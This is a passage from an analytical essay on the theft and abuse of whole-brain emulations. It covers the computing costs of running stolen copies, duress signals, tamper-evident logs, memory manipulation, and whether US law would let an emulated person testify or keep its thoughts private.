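This protection disappears if the thief can steal the computing time as well. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) make enforceable property rights over computing time one of their main conditions for emulation to be comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states more. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because chips would be slower and its effects more gradual. They predict less confidently that scanning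 brains before fully understanding them might also be safer, because it would increase the initial number of emulations, not because it would make a stolen mind harder to edit.

Criminals already steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency. Mining splits into independent pieces that can run on scattered machines, but an emulation spread across hacked computers around the world would run hundreds of times slower than a living brain because of signal delays between them. To run it at normal speed, a thief would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips in one place. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use 7 to 28 megawatts, about as much as 6,000 to 23,000 American homes. Unless the thief ran the data centre, its operator would probably notice a theft on that scale.

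Cheaper chips would weaken all of these limits. At today's prices, the $146,000 that a scam worker brings in each year would pay for two to seven hours of running an emulation. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 1,200 to 4,800 for an emulation running all year to break even on the same work. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. If that continued, the emulation would break even in the 2050s.

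By 2048, around when Schons expects the first human emulation, the same trend would have reduced the cost to roughly $45 to $180 an hour, so the first thieves might not face today's prices. The price would protect people for longer if emulation arrived early, or if memory got cheaper more slowly than computing power, because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs.

### Harm without any gain

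RAND's two main reasons for protecting weights are the company's intellectual property and national security. Both concern what a thief could do to other people with the model. If a thief steals the weights but never gets anything useful out of them, the company has lost a secret, but the theft has done little other harm, and none to the weights themselves.

An emulated person who refused to cooperate could deny the thief their skills and perhaps their secrets, but couldn't stop the thief from exploiting their suffering. Traffickers in the scam compounds show captives' relatives the abuse over video calls to make them pay a ransom. A thief could do the same with an emulation, however firmly the person refused. Refusing might make things worse, because the thief could respond by inflicting more pain or experimenting with edits. In Gizmodo, Sandberg warns that some emulations might have lives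 not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. A failed edit could leave someone in either condition.

The harm also depends on whether the thief runs the copy. A stored copy that never ran would presumably feel nothing, though the original would have to live knowing that somebody could start it at any time. A running copy would be a captive even if the thief gave it no work and asked it no questions. It would remember a home and a family, and might have no way to reach them.

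No one could reliably undo the theft, either. Casper and colleagues point out that a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall copies other people have downloaded. Someone who found and freed one stolen copy of a person couldn't be sure there were no others. The high cost of running an emulation would at least limit how many captives a thief could hold at once, and for how long. As the cost fell, a thief who had got nothing from the first copy could afford to start another.

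## Can an emulated person report an attack and testify about it?

A company relies on access logs, traffic alerts and decoys to detect the theft of its weights, and a thief who gets past all of them may leave no trace. An emulated person, unlike a weights file, might be able to report what happened to them. They could also describe things that never show up in data traffic, such as a bribe, a threat or an engineer's odd question. How much they could report depends on which version of them investigators can reach.

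### What each version would know

As Sandberg warned, the original would usually notice nothing when someone copied their file. The original could still help detect the theft later if the thief used the copy carelessly. If a stranger on the phone mentioned something the original had never told anyone, the original would have good reason to think that a copy exists, and could estimate its age. A caller who knows about a quarrel in March but not the reconciliation in April is probably working from a copy made in between. A thief can avoid this by never contacting the original, so detecting such a theft would still depend on logs and alarms.

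A stolen copy that was running would know much more, unless the thief had built a convincing imitation of its old home. It would have heard the thief's questions, which show what the thief wants, and it would know which secrets it had given away. But the thief could hold it captive with no outside connection. If the thief wanted it to plead with relatives for a ransom, the thief could record the plea, restart the copy if it slipped in a clue, and send only a recording without one.

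The copy's best chance to testify would come after a police raid. Each saved state on the thief's drives would hold the copy's memories up to the moment it was saved, and a thief who restarted the copy often might leave dozens of them. The latest state wouldn't include conversations that the thief had erased by restarting the copy from an earlier state, but another might, so investigators could learn a lot by running several. Each would wake up believing it was still a captive, and afterwards somebody would have to pay to keep it running or decide to pause it.

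An emulated person still living with their host could report an approach or a threat while there was time to stop the attack. They could repeat a recruiter's offer, describe the recruiter's voice and say which employee had asked about the custodians. An outside recruiter would find it hard to silence the person, but a corrupt employee of the host could cut off their calls, restore a state saved before the threat or try to edit their memory. Cutting off calls is the easiest of these to do and the easiest for a friend outside to notice. If the employee restored the earlier state, the person would sincerely say that nothing had happened. If an attacker altered the person's loyalties, the person might not notice the change, though an old friend might.

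### Signalling under threat

Sometimes an attacker needs the person to keep talking to outsiders, for instance to tell a custodian that they want to move to a new host. The person would then need a duress signal, a covert sign that they are acting under threat. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), analysed such signals for ordinary computer users. A panic password looks like a normal one to an onlooker but secretly tells the recipient that something is wrong. They make four assumptions about the attacker:

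1. The attacker knows how the scheme works, and only the passwords are secret.
2. The attacker can see what the user types.
3. The attacker can force the user to log in repeatedly, with a different password each time.
4. The attacker can make the user write down several passwords and then choose the order at random.

The simplest scheme, which some burglar alarms use, has one normal password and one panic password. An emulated person might tell a custodian "I slept well" on an ordinary call and "I slept fine" under threat. The custodian would answer both the same way but would send an inspector after hearing the second.

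Forced repetition defeats this scheme if the attacker only needs the custodian to accept one request and the custodian ignores requests that come with the panic phrase. The attacker can make the person call twice, with a different phrase each time, and the custodian will accept one of the two requests. An attacker who wants to avoid any alarm gains nothing from a second call, because the first may already have raised one. Picking a phrase at random from a written list also works half the time with two phrases, or one time in ten with one real phrase and nine panic phrases.

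Clark and Hengartner first propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different passwords within a set period. The order doesn't matter, so the lock doesn't reveal which password was real. This works against a robber at a cash machine, who has to leave soon, but a host could wait for years. Against patient attackers, they propose a very large set of panic passwords. The real password is five dictionary words, any other five dictionary words raise the alarm, and anything else produces an error. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 10<sup>22</sup> combinations, so the attacker can't exhaust them by repetition, and many typing mistakes would produce an error instead of a false alarm.

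All of these schemes assume that users know when they are under threat. An attacker who held a copy of an emulation could stage an ordinary weekly call, with an imitation of the custodian's face and voice. The copy would see no reason to raise an alarm and would use the real password. If it became suspicious, the attacker could restart it and improve the imitation. The attacker could then order the original to use exactly that password. Someone able to read the password from the emulation's synapses wouldn't even have to stage a call. (This is an inference, since Clark and Hengartner had living users in mind.)

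Changing the password on every call would help against an outside thief, because a copy stolen earlier would know only an expired password. The person should also choose the first password after the scan, since every copy of the scan would contain any password chosen earlier. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner recommend setting and resetting passwords only in a place free of coercion, such as a bank branch. An emulation has no such place on its host's machines. A host that had broken into its own chips could copy the emulation an hour before each call, and that copy would know the current password.

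The schemes also need a recipient who isn't working with the attacker, so the signal should go to an outside custodian rather than the host's support staff. The person couldn't safely get confirmation that the alarm had worked. Clark and Hengartner point out the same problem in online voting, where a receipt that proved to a voter that the system had discarded a coerced ballot would also prove it to the coercer.

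### Evidence to support a report

A host could dismiss a report as confusion or a software fault, so the person would need evidence that the host doesn't control. One option is a log of every copy, pause, restart and edit, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. If the machine sent the latest hash to an outside custodian every few minutes, the host couldn't rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed chaining records like this in 1991, and their company later printed a weekly hash in the New York Times, where nobody could alter it. The chain protects only entries the machine has already written, so it wouldn't help if a host that controlled the chips copied the person without logging it.

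Regular conversations with a custodian would reveal some of what the log didn't record. A person who doesn't remember last week's call has probably been rolled back to a state from before it. The host could still erase events between calls, but a person restored to a state from two hours earlier would find on the next call that it was two hours later than they thought. To hide the gap, the host could run the emulation 10% faster for 20 hours, or claim that the person had slept longer than they had. Calls at unpredictable times would make the gap harder to hide.

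An auditor could also rerun the simulation from an earlier saved state, supply the same inputs and check whether the result matched the later state. A mismatch would mean that the records were incomplete or that someone had intervened. Comparing the two saved states directly wouldn't show much, because ordinary learning would also have changed the person's state. For the rerun to work, the designers would have to make the simulation exactly repeatable, and the host would have to keep everything the person saw and heard, along with the random numbers.

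At the rental prices estimated earlier, rerunning five minutes would cost about $1,700 to $6,700, and rerunning a week would cost $3.4 million to $13.4 million. A second copy of the person would also have to live through those minutes, including any threat made in them. An auditor should therefore rerun the emulation only in a serious dispute and with the person's agreement.

### Memory that others can edit

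Ordinary memory is unreliable. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of events from their childhood, including a false one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to remember the false event, at least in part. An attacker who could edit an emulation might plant a memory directly, but this would probably be too difficult with the first emulations.

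Staging an event would be much easier, because everything an emulation sees and hears arrives as data. A host could show the person a convincing scene in which a rival company's engineer threatened them. The person would remember really experiencing the threat, so they would honestly give a false account. A host could also restart a witness many times, discuss the events differently each time, and send to court only the version whose account suited the host, without that version knowing about the others.

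A court could reasonably treat the testimony as evidence of what the person experienced, and ask for separate evidence of who produced the experience and how often the host had restarted the person. Testimony that the person remembered no attack would prove very little. Details that investigators can check independently, such as a payment to a named engineer, would be useful even if the court distrusted the person's memory.

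### Could an emulation be a witness?

US Federal Rule of Evidence 601 makes every person competent to testify unless another rule provides otherwise, and many states have a similar rule. A court would therefore have to decide whether an emulation was a person. Some states have passed or proposed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, apparently without considering emulations.

| State | Status | Some of what it excludes | Would it cover an emulation? |
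|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | "Artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects" | Unclear |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | "Artificial intelligence" and "an inanimate object" | Unclear, but probably |
| Tennessee | Became law in April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware, machines | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee in April 2026 | Software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" | Almost certainly |

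The Tennessee entry is based on the summary on FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker. An emulation would be a software program. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by declaring every AI system nonsentient for all purposes of state law, so an Ohio court could not accept that an emulation had suffered.

The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) doesn't define artificial intelligence. An emulation's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is human and that only the hardware is artificial. *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) makes a similar distinction, naming artificial intelligences and emulated humans separately. But a court might still call the computer an inanimate object, and Utah defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens, a definition that would be hard for software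 to meet.

The Idaho law, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), prohibits granting personhood to AI, but an emulation might argue that it was only keeping the personhood it had before the scan. That argument would be difficult to make if a doctor had already declared the original dead. Utah's law also forbids courts to recognise personhood in AI, which seems to rule out this argument.

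The lawmakers' stated aims don't settle whether the law would treat an emulation as human. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the House sponsor describes the law as protecting rights that belong to humans, "not databases, computers, or artificial intelligence," but an emulation would be a human mind stored in a database.

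Legislators can correct a definition when they notice a problem. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that Idaho's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and that the sponsor added "nonhuman" after the first hearing, apparently because humans are animals too. But *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), which counts at least nine states with such laws or bills, objects that none of them sets a date for review or distinguishes today's AI from later systems. The count includes North Dakota, where legislators replaced the proposed ban with a general definition of "person" (Liebman, 2026), and Oklahoma, where the House passed a bill 94 to 2. The Oklahoma bill seems not to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a state with almost no AI regulation three months later.

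Liebman notes that only a legal person has standing to bring a case, so an emulation without personhood couldn't sue an abusive host in its own name. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) describe a possible consequence in the television series *Upload*, where uploaded characters could be forced to work endlessly under threat of deletion, with no legal recourse.

A court might still hear an emulation's account by treating it as the output of a machine. US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts, but the rule covers only statements by people. For this reason, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that a marker that Google Earth had automatically placed on a map wasn't hearsay. A lawyer could try the same argument for an emulation and call an expert to explain why the machine was reliable. Denying that the emulation is a person could therefore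 make it easier to use its words without cross-examination. State laws also don't control who counts as a person under the US Constitution or who may testify in a federal criminal trial.

If courts did accept emulations as witnesses, several might share the same past. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says copies would have privileged information about each other, which would make them obvious witnesses. A copy would know what the original remembered at the moment of copying, including unwritten plans. It wouldn't know what the original did next, though it might guess well. Sandberg also asks whether every copy would be guilty of what the original did before the copying. The answer would affect whether a copy could refuse to testify.

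### Would reading a saved state count as testimony?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that nobody may be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against himself. Courts apply this to testimony but not to physical evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), for example, the Supreme Court let the police use a blood sample that a doctor had taken despite the suspect's objections. A saved state is hard to classify because it is a physical record that contains a person's thoughts.

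*Incriminating Thoughts* (Farahany, 2012) replaces the two categories with four. Evidence can identify someone, as a fingerprint does; arise automatically, like a racing pulse; be memorialised in photographs, papers or memories; or be uttered, aloud or silently. Since *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court has generally not protected the contents of papers that nobody forced a person to write. Nobody forces a person to form memories either, so treating memories like papers could leave an emulation's memories unprotected.

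By that reasoning, police could read a memory directly from a saved state, but starting the emulation and making it answer a question would be compelled testimony. The protection would shrink as researchers got better at reading synapses. This extends Farahany's categories from living brains to stored ones, which a court might refuse to do. *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control* (2010), by the law professor Dov Fox, argues that the usual reasons for separating testimony from physical evidence can't explain why most people think police shouldn't extract thoughts from a suspect's head.

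The closest recent cases are about unlocking phones, and courts disagree. In *State v. Diamond*, Minnesota's courts let police make a suspect use his fingerprint. MIT's *On Deniability and Duress* explains that the courts treated the fingerprint like a blood or handwriting sample. In January 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown*, because unlocking the phone showed that the suspect knew how to open it and had control over it. Neither ruling would matter much if outside custodians held shares of the key to a saved state, because police could order them to hand over those shares without the emulated person doing anything.

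The right to silence also protects people only from being compelled to incriminate themselves. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court let the tax authorities get a woman's records from her accountant because they hadn't compelled the woman herself to do anything. If the law treated two copies of an emulation as two people, prosecutors might compel one to reveal what both remembered and use it against the other. A copy that could be charged with the same crime could refuse to testify, unless prosecutors granted it immunity. An emulation that the law recognised only as a kind of company would have less protection, since companies have no right to silence.

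### Neural-data laws

Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The Colorado and California laws define neural data as information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. The scan used to build an emulation might not qualify, because photographs of dead brain tissue record structure instead of activity. Any recordings from the living brain would fit the definitions better. Colorado also protects a wider class of biological data, but only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. It is doubtful whether the laws protect people who have died, or whether a simulated nervous system would count as a nervous system.

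If these laws did apply, they would treat a stolen scan as leaked personal data. They mainly regulate what data businesses may collect, when businesses need consent and when they must delete the data, so they don't distinguish between keeping a scan on a drive and running it as a captive. Deletion is a common remedy for misused data. In 2023, for example, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete brain recordings of Guido Girardi, a former senator. The same order would kill the victim if the stolen data were an emulation that had been running for a year.
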